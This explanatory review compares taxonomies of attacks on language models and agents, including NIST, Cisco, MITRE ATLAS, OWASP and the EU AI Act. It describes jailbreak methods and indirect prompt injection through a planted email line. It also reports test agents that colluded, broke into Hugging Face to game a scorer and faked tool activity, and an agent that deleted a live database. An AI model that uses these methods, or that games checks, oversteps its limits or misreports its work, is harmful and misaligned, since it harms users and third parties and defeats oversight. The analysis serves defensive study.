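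A developer first trains a language model on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model acquires many abilities this way, including some the developer doesn't want people to use. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This makes harmful answers less likely, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can try to recover the abilities that produce them.

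In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed, and NIST's taxonomy uses them to sort jailbreaks devised by hand. One is that a model has competing objectives. Developers want it to follow instructions, to stay in a requested style or role, and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker tries to make these aims conflict, for example by asking the model to play a character who would not refuse. Asking for an informal style can also make a refusal less likely, because models usually refuse in formal language.

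Another method in this group relies on the way a model writes. It chooses each token in the light of the tokens before it, so the opening of a reply strongly affects the rest. Suppose a model opens 99 per cent of its replies to some harmful request with a refusal and 1 per cent with agreement, and that it goes on to comply in 80 per cent of the replies that open with agreement. If it never complies after opening with a refusal, it complies in

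0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8 per cent

of cases. An attacker who could reliably make the model open with agreement would raise this to about 80 per cent. The model has the same parameters as before, and a developer who tested it only with plain requests would have thought it fairly safe.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training. A model may have learned to read a rare language or a simple code from internet text, while its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary requests in common languages. It then understands a harmful request in that language or code but doesn't refuse it. As a model learns to read more kinds of input, its developer therefore has more kinds to cover in safety training.

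NIST corrected its account of this cause in the 2025 edition, which explains that the unusual input has to lie outside the safety training but inside the training that gave the model its abilities. In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues had described such inputs as lying outside the model's standard training data, and suggested that some of them worked by confusing the model, though a model that could not make sense of a request could hardly give a useful answer to it.

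Attackers can also automate the search for prompts that work. Some use the methods that produce adversarial examples to look for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply with agreement. Certain strings work for any request, and some found on a model with public parameters also work on models that attackers can only query. In another approach, one language model writes prompts, a second, the target, answers them, and a third judges the replies. The 2024 edition reports that this can produce a jailbreak in only dozens of queries. In an attack called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless-looking questions and works towards the forbidden answer over several turns.

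Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that models remained "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection, a class of attacks in which they include many jailbreaks. The leading models of late 2026 are all newer, so that conclusion does not cover them, and they may well be harder to jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues also warn there that any evaluation describes a model at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do. A low attack success rate in a developer's own tests would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

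The weaknesses of the main defences are less specific to a particular time. A developer can put a second model in front of the chatbot to detect harmful requests, but attackers can target the detector too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the chatbot. Another defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, which multiplies the computation needed and may make the answers worse. None of these methods has been proven secure. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume, when designing systems, that a model exposed to malicious users will sometimes produce malicious output.

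### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

NIST's draft of March 2023 had no class for jailbreaks. In it, Oprea and Vassilev listed only three attacker goals for all types of system: availability, integrity and privacy. They defined an integrity attack as one that results in incorrect predictions, which does not cover an accurate answer to a forbidden question. Near the end of the draft, they discussed chatbots and conceded that the potential harms went beyond those in their scheme. They described an attacker who changes the subject of a conversation so that the chatbot gives an unsuspecting user misleading or harmful advice, but they did not discuss users who harm other people.

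The January 2024 edition separated generative systems from predictive ones and added a fourth attacker goal, abuse, for generative systems. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that abuse occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples were promoting hate speech, generating media that incites violence, and creating text, images or code for cyberattacks. They defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection for the purpose of abuse.

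This definition was very broad, because almost any attacker uses a system for their own objectives. The edition also placed fraud, the spread of malware and the manipulation of users through indirect prompt injection under abuse. One example was an attack that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, but integrity already covered wrong answers like this. The overlap was clearest for attacks that make a chatbot summarise a document incorrectly, which the edition listed under both integrity and abuse.

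The March 2025 edition replaced the category of abuse with misuse enablement. Vassilev and colleagues define this as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, including safety training and system prompts. Misleading answers, fraudulent recommendations and malicious links that reach a user through indirect prompt injection now come under integrity.

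The new definition depends on whether the attacker gets past a barrier, whereas the old one depended on what the attacker used the system for. Four cases show the difference:

| Case | Abuse (2024) | Misuse enablement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster gets the same emails from a model that has no restrictions | Yes, judging by the edition's examples | No, because there is nothing to circumvent |
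| A customer gets a shop's support bot to debug a program | Yes, if read literally | Only if the shop has restricted the bot and the customer gets round the restriction |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model to stop refusing, but has not yet used it | Not yet | Yes |

The phishing emails harm their recipients equally in the first two cases, but the 2025 definition includes only the jailbreak. The definition covers attacks on safeguards, and the model in the other case never had any. With the retrained model, by contrast, someone has removed the safeguards but nobody has yet come to harm. "Enablement" describes this accurately because the attack makes misuse possible, whether or not any follows.

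Neither definition requires harm, as the support bot example shows. Under the 2024 wording, a customer who gets free programming help has repurposed the bot. Under the 2025 wording, the customer has circumvented a technical restriction if the system prompt tells the bot to discuss only orders and deliveries and the customer persuades it to do otherwise. If the shop never wrote such an instruction, there was no restriction to circumvent. The 2025 definition mentions preventing harm to others only as an example of what a restriction might be for.

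A barrier is easier to check for than an attacker's intention. A developer can test whether a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it, which is good evidence of circumvention. Cases where the model never refuses are less clear. Suppose the fraudster asks for a friendly reminder to staff to renew their passwords, then adds a fraudulent link. Whether this is misuse enablement depends on whether the fraudster chose the innocent wording to avoid a refusal, so the definition still depends on the attacker's intention.

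The edition's index lists only prompt injection under the new category, misuse, although the text also describes retraining a model to remove its refusals and poisoning its training data so that a secret phrase works as a jailbreak. The edition also leaves some doubt about where jailbreaks belong. The glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, but the section on indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is someone else, lists jailbreaking as a technique for violating integrity.

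NIST has said little about why it changed the term. Its summary of the revisions mentions only that the section on generative AI was "updated and restructured" to reflect recent developments and the way businesses use the technology. NIST was already using the word "misuse" elsewhere. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published draft guidelines on managing misuse risk from powerful general-purpose models. One member each from that institute and its British counterpart joined the taxonomy's authors for the 2025 edition. These connections may explain the new term, but the evidence is circumstantial.

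### Whether misuse is a security goal

Vassilev and colleagues argue for a fourth category on the grounds that the techniques do not depend on the content. Developers restrict different things, but a method for getting round one restriction often works on others and on other models. Researchers can therefore classify the methods without agreeing on which outputs are harmful. The strings that make a model agree to any request are good evidence for this, since the same string can help one person obtain malware and another obtain propaganda.

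A further reason is that someone who thought only about confidentiality, integrity and availability might not consider some of the remedies for misuse. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, try to erase that knowledge from a trained model, or add a watermark (a hidden signal) that identifies text as machine-written. These measures reduce the damage after a jailbreak has succeeded, and they help people other than the model's owner and users. They don't keep a service running or make its answers more accurate. However, attackers have recovered knowledge that had supposedly been erased, and removing harmful text from the training data can leave a model worse at recognising it.

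One can object that misuse is a breach of policy rather than a security failure, because the developer chooses the restrictions. If one company allows violent fiction and another forbids it, the same prompt is ordinary use of the first company's model and an attack on the second's. A company can also lift its restriction at any time, and the same prompt then stops being an attack. Sokhansanj made a similar point about distillation when he objected to treating every breach of the terms of service as theft.

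The phrase "technical restrictions" partly answers this objection. NIST's definition does not cover a user who breaks the terms of service without meeting any safeguard. Security has also always depended partly on owners' choices, such as who may read a file. However, a system prompt is a poor example of a technical restriction, because it consists of ordinary sentences that the model may or may not follow. If a shop moves the words "discuss only orders" from its terms of service to its system prompt, a customer who ignores them may have carried out an attack rather than just broken a rule.

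The objection that jailbreaks belong under integrity is harder to answer. Under NIST's 2025 definition, an attacker violates integrity by making a system fail at its intended objectives. If refusing harmful requests is one of those objectives, every successful jailbreak meets the definition. The 2006 axes support the same conclusion. A model that refuses a request is rejecting an input, as a spam filter rejects an email, and an attack that gets a bad input accepted is an exploratory integrity attack. When a separate detector screens the requests, the attacker has to evade a classifier.

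Most integrity violations of generative systems harm people who trust the output. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who exploit the trust that users and businesses place in a system. By contrast, a fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a good phishing email is not deceived. Here, "integrity violation" describes what happened to the safeguard, while "misuse" describes what the attacker wanted from the model. A taxonomy that sorts attacks by goal therefore has reason to include misuse, even though the same technique then appears under more than one heading.

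NIST does not apply this reasoning consistently. A criminal who disguises malware to get it past a detector also circumvents a technical restriction, and the eventual victims are also third parties. Yet NIST classes this as evasion, under integrity, because the detector is a predictive system and the misuse category covers only generative ones. That category is useful because generative models can produce harmful things themselves, whereas a detector only lets them through. But this distinction is about what the system can do, and the attackers' methods and aims may be much the same.

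### Cisco's combined framework

NIST's category doesn't specify which outputs are harmful, and a company that wants to test its chatbot needs to decide this. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) put attacks and harmful outputs into one taxonomy. The researchers work for Cisco, an American company that sells networking and security products. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, availability attacks and integrity compromise. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. In their view, the two need a common framework because attackers often target both at once, for example by using prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing data.

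The framework has 19 objectives (what an attacker wants), 40 techniques and 112 more detailed subtechniques. A separate list covers 25 types of harmful content, such as malware, hate speech, self-harm and unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues connect the two by making harmful content one of the 19 objectives and listing the 25 types as its subtechniques.

The fraudster's phishing email would appear in three places. The method used to obtain it falls under the objective "Jailbreak", the email itself under harmful content as a scam, and its use under "System Misuse", which includes generating spam and scams. If the fraudster used a model without restrictions, only the last two would apply. The framework therefore covers the case that NIST's 2025 definition leaves out. A company could also use the framework to plan tests, and Chang and colleagues recommend checking whether various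 jailbreak methods can produce each type of content.

The combination makes the categories less orderly. Chang and colleagues say that objectives are the "why" of an attack and techniques the "how", but few people jailbreak a model for its own sake. In their own examples, a jailbreak is a means of obtaining hate speech, malware code or disinformation. Hate speech does not fit as a subtechnique, because subtechniques are supposed to be variants of a method. The content list also includes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model can produce without any attacker. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful outputs need not result from attacks, but the taxonomy still places them under an attacker's objective, so a company counting attacks by objective would first have to separate out the accidents.

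Chang and colleagues also rate the existing catalogues on seven dimensions. The table gives their ratings for ATLAS, for NIST's taxonomy and for their own framework:

| Dimension | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy | Cisco's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Yes |
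| Multiple types of data, such as text and images | No | Partial | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Everything in one scheme | No | Partial | Yes |

They say that ATLAS has gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that use several types of data, and the coordination of AI agents. They add that it is based on documented attacks rather than possible future ones, and that it does not prescribe controls or governance practices, so an organisation has to combine it with other frameworks.

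Cisco's perfect score deserves some scepticism. Its researchers chose the dimensions, several of which match the design principles of their own framework. They were also assessing a taxonomy that Cisco helped produce. Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, worked with NIST on the 2025 edition, and the title page lists two authors under Cisco. A "yes" means that the scheme includes a subject, which is much easier than describing it well.

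Some criticisms of ATLAS are also more serious than others. Waiting for documented attacks makes a catalogue slower to add entries, but it keeps out attacks that nobody has carried out. The lack of content categories is more a matter of scope. A catalogue of attack techniques can describe how people get past a model's refusals without listing everything a model should refuse. Its maintainers then don't have to decide whether profanity, which is on Cisco's list, belongs in the same list as terrorism.

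## Taking control of AI agents

Anyone who takes control of an AI agent can use whatever its owner has let it use, such as files, passwords and payment accounts. A fraudster who gets a jailbroken chatbot to write a phishing email still has to send it, but an agent with an email tool could also send it from its owner's account. To take control, an attacker may only need to leave text where the agent will read it. The attacker doesn't have to be a user of the agent or break into anything.

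### One channel for data and instructions

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as ordinary software combined with one or more language models. The software gives the model two kinds of tools. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching the web or opening a file, while execution tools change something, for example by sending an email or running a command. Many agents also have a memory that lasts between sessions.

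In *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop of four steps. The model plans, it selects a tool, the software runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

An agent's context is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the output of every tool so far. Labels show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the labels are tokens too, and the model processes them in the same way as everything else, so only its training makes it less likely to treat a sentence on a web page as a request.

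Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, and it is hard to see how a simple one would work, because users often reasonably want an agent to act on what it reads, as in "Do what Maria asks in her last email."

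Developers usually intend agents to follow an order of authority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this order as the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, and last the environment, which includes everything the agent reads. Most agents nevertheless treat material from the environment as trustworthy. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and identifies it as the source of every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools.

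Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness through instructions planted in a web page, document or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that cleaning up the material and marking it off clearly both help, but not reliably. They advise developers to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to check its output before any tool acts on it. Limiting what the agent can read and do is safer still, but Kim and colleagues point out that the features that make an agent flexible also give attackers more ways to attack it. An agent that reads only its owner's documents and can't change anything is hard to exploit but much less useful.

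### A planted line in an email

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and a colleague has decided to play a joke:

1. The colleague sends an ordinary email about lunch. At the bottom is a line asking any AI assistant to give its summary the title "Penguin News".
2. The employee asks for the summary, and the model calls the tool that fetches new mail.
3. The software adds the text of all the messages to the model's context, including the line about penguins.
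4. The model writes an accurate summary under the title "Penguin News".

The employee never asked for the title, and the colleague has no access to the assistant. With a different planted line, the same four steps can serve quite different goals.

| Version | What the planted line asks for | What the assistant must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | A silly title | Write the summary |
| Theft | Copies of recent contracts, sent to an outside address | Search and send mail |
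| Sabotage | Deletion of the invitations to Thursday's meeting | Delete mail |
| Fraud | A note in the summary that a supplier has new bank details | Write the summary |
| Persistence | A saved "preference" for the penguin title | Write to its own memory |

An assistant without permission to send or delete mail couldn't carry out the theft or the sabotage. The fraud needs no more permissions than the prank, because the employee would make the payment. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing email wouldn't prevent the fraud either, since no email goes out.

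In the persistence version, the title reappears every morning, even after the employee has deleted the colleague's email. An attacker could save something more harmful than a title. Persistence has little value in itself, and the attacker wants it to enable a later theft or fraud. This complicates a taxonomy that sorts attacks by goal, because the saved instruction may be an attack's only visible effect for weeks.

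### From demonstrations to incidents

Greshake and colleagues, who named indirect prompt injection in 2023, listed six kinds of threat: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Intrusion included lasting control of a system, and malware included prompts that spread themselves from one system to another. The penguin title would be a harmless example of manipulated content. The list already went well beyond wrong answers, but it mixed final aims with steps towards them, such as intrusion, which is generally a means to another end.

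EchoLeak, one of the best-known cases since then, also involved an email assistant. In June 2025, researchers showed that this vulnerability allowed a specially written email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider. The attack required the victim to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but not to click on anything in it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, notes that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's permissions. Ordinary access controls would therefore have treated the leak as an authorised user reading permitted files.

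Whether EchoLeak counts as an incident depends on the definition. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, even though the paper cited for it has "real-world exploit" in its title. The registry contains 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, and the distinction between incidents and demonstrations affects most of them.

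| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involved a victim. A count of published attacks on agents therefore mostly measures how active researchers are. Kumar and colleagues also warn against reading the table as failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures went unreported.

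Controlled tests can measure how often attacks succeed, but only for particular models and attacks. AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agent hijacking, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated workplaces. It checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring money, instead of judging its words. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported using AgentDojo to test an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers then designed new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

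The institute repeated each attack 25 times, because an attacker can send more than one email. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion trials, so the agent appears to have resisted certain instructions consistently. Newer models may resist many more instructions, but the jump from 11 to 81 per cent is a reason to distrust any low success rate measured only with attacks the developer already knew.

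Attacks on memory have worked too. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that uses only ordinary queries to insert false records into an agent's memory, and which succeeded in doing so 98.2 per cent of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often the records later caused harm.

### What the catalogues added

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, from April 2025, separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make more serious. It also covers accidents, since a failure mode does not need an attacker. In its case study, again of an email assistant, Microsoft's testers sent an email that planted an instruction in the assistant's memory, telling it to forward certain internal messages. This worked in 40 per cent of trials at first. When the testers told the assistant to check its memory before answering emails,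 a change that would normally make it more helpful, the rate rose above 80 per cent.

In September 2025 MITRE added a group of attack techniques involving AI agents to ATLAS. Context poisoning means planting text in an agent's memory or in a running conversation to influence what it does later. Credential harvesting means using the agent to find passwords and keys, for instance in the documents it can search. Exfiltration through tools means using the agent's permitted functions to send data out. The email attack that steals contracts uses this last technique, through the agent's send function.

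ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage, such as gaining access, staying in or getting data out. One attack can have an entry at every stage, so a planted email that gets an agent to save an instruction and later leak contracts can be listed under both persistence and theft. However, a list of stages may not show the attacker's final goal, because thieves and saboteurs can use the same steps until the last one.

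OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links many of the entries to incidents. MCP, in the fourth row, stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
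| Tool Misuse | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | None |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or altered component | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | False information steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
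| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds reliable | None |
| Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. One of those, EchoLeak, has no documented victim. For the other four, Sotiropoulos's slides give invented scenarios, such as a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant said it had verified the supplier. This scenario is plausible and similar to the fraud version of the planted email, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

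The entries overlap. The attack that uses a planted email to steal contracts starts as goal hijack and ends as tool misuse, and it is also memory poisoning if the assistant saves the instruction. The overlap does little harm in a guide to priorities, but people using the list to count attacks would first have to agree on which stage to count.

Agreement between the catalogues is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share sources and people. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Microsoft's list of failure modes refers to OWASP's earlier list of agent threats. OWASP's review board for the new list included Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and two members of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them.

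MITRE's next large piece of work on agents, published in February 2026, was an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, files and accounts. The investigation's case studies for ATLAS covered control panels that owners had left open to the internet, a malicious add-on, a link that could give an attacker control, and planted instructions that made the agent take further orders from an outsider.

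Only the last of these depends mainly on how a language model reads text. The others start from familiar faults in the software around the model. NIST's taxonomy leaves these faults out, but MITRE had good reason to include them, because once an attacker controls an agent, it makes little difference to the owner whether the weak point was the panel or the model.

### Three surveys and the same email

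Three surveys published in 2026 classify attacks on agents in different ways. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven attacker goals:

1. Stealing data
2. Subverting integrity or bypassing safety rules
3. Gaining privileges or unauthorised access
4. Wasting resources or running up bills
5. Fraud
6. Persistence
7. Compromising the supply chain

They then divide the goals into enablers, which give an attacker more power, and outcomes, which do the damage. Privileges, persistence and supply-chain compromise are enablers, while theft, wasted resources and fraud are outcomes. Subverted integrity can be either, depending on whether the attacker wants to break a rule for its own sake or to make something else possible.

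Chu keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability as the only goals and also describes an attacker by position, knowledge and persistence (one-shot or lasting). Chu uses a separate scale for the time between planting an attack and its effect. The effect may come within one call to the model, within one session, in a later session, or at no fixed time, as with a hidden trigger in the model's parameters.

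The third survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), sorts 32 families of threat chiefly by the part of the agent where the compromise appears, such as its reasoning, memory or tools. For each family, it also records the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates, and the types of agent on which researchers have tested it.

| Planted email | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Chu | Baek and colleagues |
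|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of contracts | Data theft, an outcome | Confidentiality, one-shot | Reasoning, then a leak of contextual data |
| Deleted invitations | Integrity, here an outcome | Integrity, one-shot | Reasoning, then tools |
| False bank details | Fraud, an outcome | Integrity, one-shot | Reasoning, and the user's trust |
| Saved preference | Persistence, an enabler | Integrity, persistent | Memory |

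The differences are clearer with a combined attack, in which the planted line tells the assistant to remember to send out any new contract every Friday. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this as a path from persistence to data theft. A defender can look for the easiest place to break the path, perhaps by requiring the user to confirm anything the assistant saves to memory. Chu classifies it as one persistent attack on confidentiality that takes effect in a later session. Chu points out that no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the theft, so a monitor that examines sessions one at a time could miss the connection. Baek and colleagues would use at least two families, memory poisoning and data leakage. They label the parts of the assistant that need repair, but deliberately leave out the order of events.

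The division into enablers and outcomes solves the problem with the list by Greshake and colleagues, which mixed steps with aims. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not apply it consistently, since their seventh goal, supply-chain compromise, is a route into a system, like the supply-chain class in NIST's index. Their table of routes links planted content to theft, subverted integrity and unauthorised access, but lists fraud only for attacks through programming interfaces and cloud services. The fraud with false bank details needs neither of those routes. Someone using the table to plan a defence for an email assistant would therefore not find fraud in the row for planted content.

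Chu's scheme avoids this trouble by having fewer goals, but it loses detail. Deleted invitations, false bank details and the penguin title are all integrity violations, although one might cost a company a fortune and another might cost it nothing. Chu says the seven layers into which the survey divides an agent are more useful for placing defences than the older types of attack. As evidence, the survey cites two real incidents with the same OWASP label, "Insecure Plugin Design". In one, a tool for sending mail through the Postmark service secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file made GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. The defence against the first is to check where a tool comes from, and the defence against the second is to run the tool's output in isolation.

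That criticism is fair but out of date. The label comes from an older OWASP list for language-model applications, and the 2025 edition no longer includes it. The Postmark tool would fall under supply chain and the Copilot case under unexpected code execution in the agentic list, which OWASP published four months before Chu's literature search ended.

Chu also gives a proof that a defence in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers share no data. This assumption doesn't hold for the combined attack, because the planted line passes through the mail tool before it reaches memory. A filter on incoming mail might catch it.

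Baek and colleagues are the most careful about wording. They separate the integrity of goals, of stored knowledge, of actions, and of the agent's judgement about whom to trust, which NIST puts under one heading. By these distinctions, the false bank details violate the agent's trust, while the deleted invitations also violate the limits on its actions. The classification takes effort to apply, however. For the family that includes indirect prompt injection, Baek and colleagues list violations of goals and trust but not of confidentiality, so anyone classifying the theft has to notice that it needs another row.

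### Agents without an attacker

All three surveys mostly assume that somebody wants the agent to misbehave. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, six days on its premises and more than a thousand transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without acknowledgement.

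The test measured how well agents could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but attacked because they wrongly expected OpenAI's version of the test to check how they had got them.

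For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion in which outsiders used exposed credentials, ran code on its servers and moved through its systems. A catalogue of techniques, such as MITRE's ATT&CK, can describe those steps whether a person or a program took them. Classifying the intrusion by goal is harder, because that means identifying whose goal it was. No criminal had planted instructions, and OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit test software, not another company's servers.

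One answer is to treat the agents as the attackers, which makes their aim fairly easy to classify. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, unauthorised access was an enabler and a false pass from the scorer would have been the outcome, a violation of integrity. But their five classes of adversary are an outside attacker, a provider of malicious content, a supply-chain attacker, an insider or developer, and a compromised service. An agent pursuing a score is none of these, although "insider" comes close. Chu's list of actors includes other agents, which fits the way the agents recruited one another but doesn't explain the first agent.

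Another answer is that this was a safety failure, not an attack. Security protects an AI system from outsiders, while safety protects outsiders from the system. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security reporting normally assumes a malicious actor who exploits a system and an operator who is harmed. They mention the OpenAI case as one that the AI caused and keep it apart from the security incidents that are their main subject. This works for OpenAI, but the same events were a security breach for Hugging Face, and it would be strange to say that nobody had attacked it.

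Baek and colleagues take a middle position. They include deceptive or misaligned behaviour when an attacker has induced it, someone has implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure, but they don't treat general alignment failures as attacks. The July case clearly fails the first two conditions, and whether it meets the third is debatable. Two of their other families describe it better. In specification gaming, an agent meets the formal test of success while defeating its purpose. In collusion, several agents coordinate to get past controls that assume they act separately. The survey records specification gaming only in studies of single agents, whereas the July case involved 1,200 agents sharing their results.

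OWASP's entry on rogue agents seems the obvious place to classify the takeover of an AI agent, but the entry doesn't require an attacker. According to Sotiropoulos, a rogue agent may evade monitoring, use tools unexpectedly and take actions of its own devising. In the entry's example, which involved no attacker, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing, as Kumar and colleagues recount.

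Sotiropoulos defines a rogue agent differently on two slides. On one, it is "misaligned or compromised". On the other, which is still marked as a release candidate and also mentions collusion, it is "compromised or malicious". The agents in July were colluding, but no outsider had compromised them, and "malicious" is an odd word for software trying to pass a test. The case belongs in the entry under the first definition, but under the second it depends on what malice means in a machine. Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, gradual drift in behaviour and compromised components as causes. The list does not include an impossible task combined with a strong tendency to seek a passing score, though one could stretch "drift" to cover it.

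Kumar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by recording separately who acted, how the event was discovered and whether anyone was harmed. Under their rules, the July case would be a failure without an attacker, in which an agent acted and a real party bore the consequences. A taxonomy of goals could adopt this approach by listing the agent as a possible actor and adding a field for whether anyone had induced its behaviour. It could then record the goal of fooling the scorer without attributing that goal to a human who never held it.

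That field would sometimes be hard to fill in. If an outsider had planted the suggestion to look at Hugging Face, much of what followed might have been the same, and investigators would have to find the planted text among tens of thousands of messages. They would also have to rely on the agents' own records. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool activity. The fakes it saw were small tests, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

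## The list of attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a short list of attacks and is legally binding, unlike NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists. The Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 15(5) deals with attackers.

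The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, begins the paragraph with a general duty. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must then include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

1. Data poisoning, which manipulates the training data set
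2. Model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
3. Adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
4. Confidentiality attacks
5. Model flaws

The list classifies attacks by different criteria. It defines the two kinds of poisoning by what the attacker tampers with, evasion by the error the attacker wants, and confidentiality attacks by the property they violate. It also includes model flaws, which aren't attacks. Overlaps do little harm in a law, because a provider has to deal with a listed attack whichever heading it comes under. Gaps matter more, since a provider might argue that it had no duty to prepare for an attack outside the list.

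### What the negotiators added

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints the Commission's original proposal beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker tries to alter | Use or performance | Use, behaviour, outputs or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| Poisoning | Training data | Training data and pre-trained components | As Parliament |
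| Deceptive inputs | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples or model evasion | As Parliament |
| Secrecy | Not listed | Confidentiality attacks | As Parliament |
| Model flaws | Listed | Listed, followed by "which could lead to harmful decision-making" | Listed without those words |
| Measures | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control | As Parliament |

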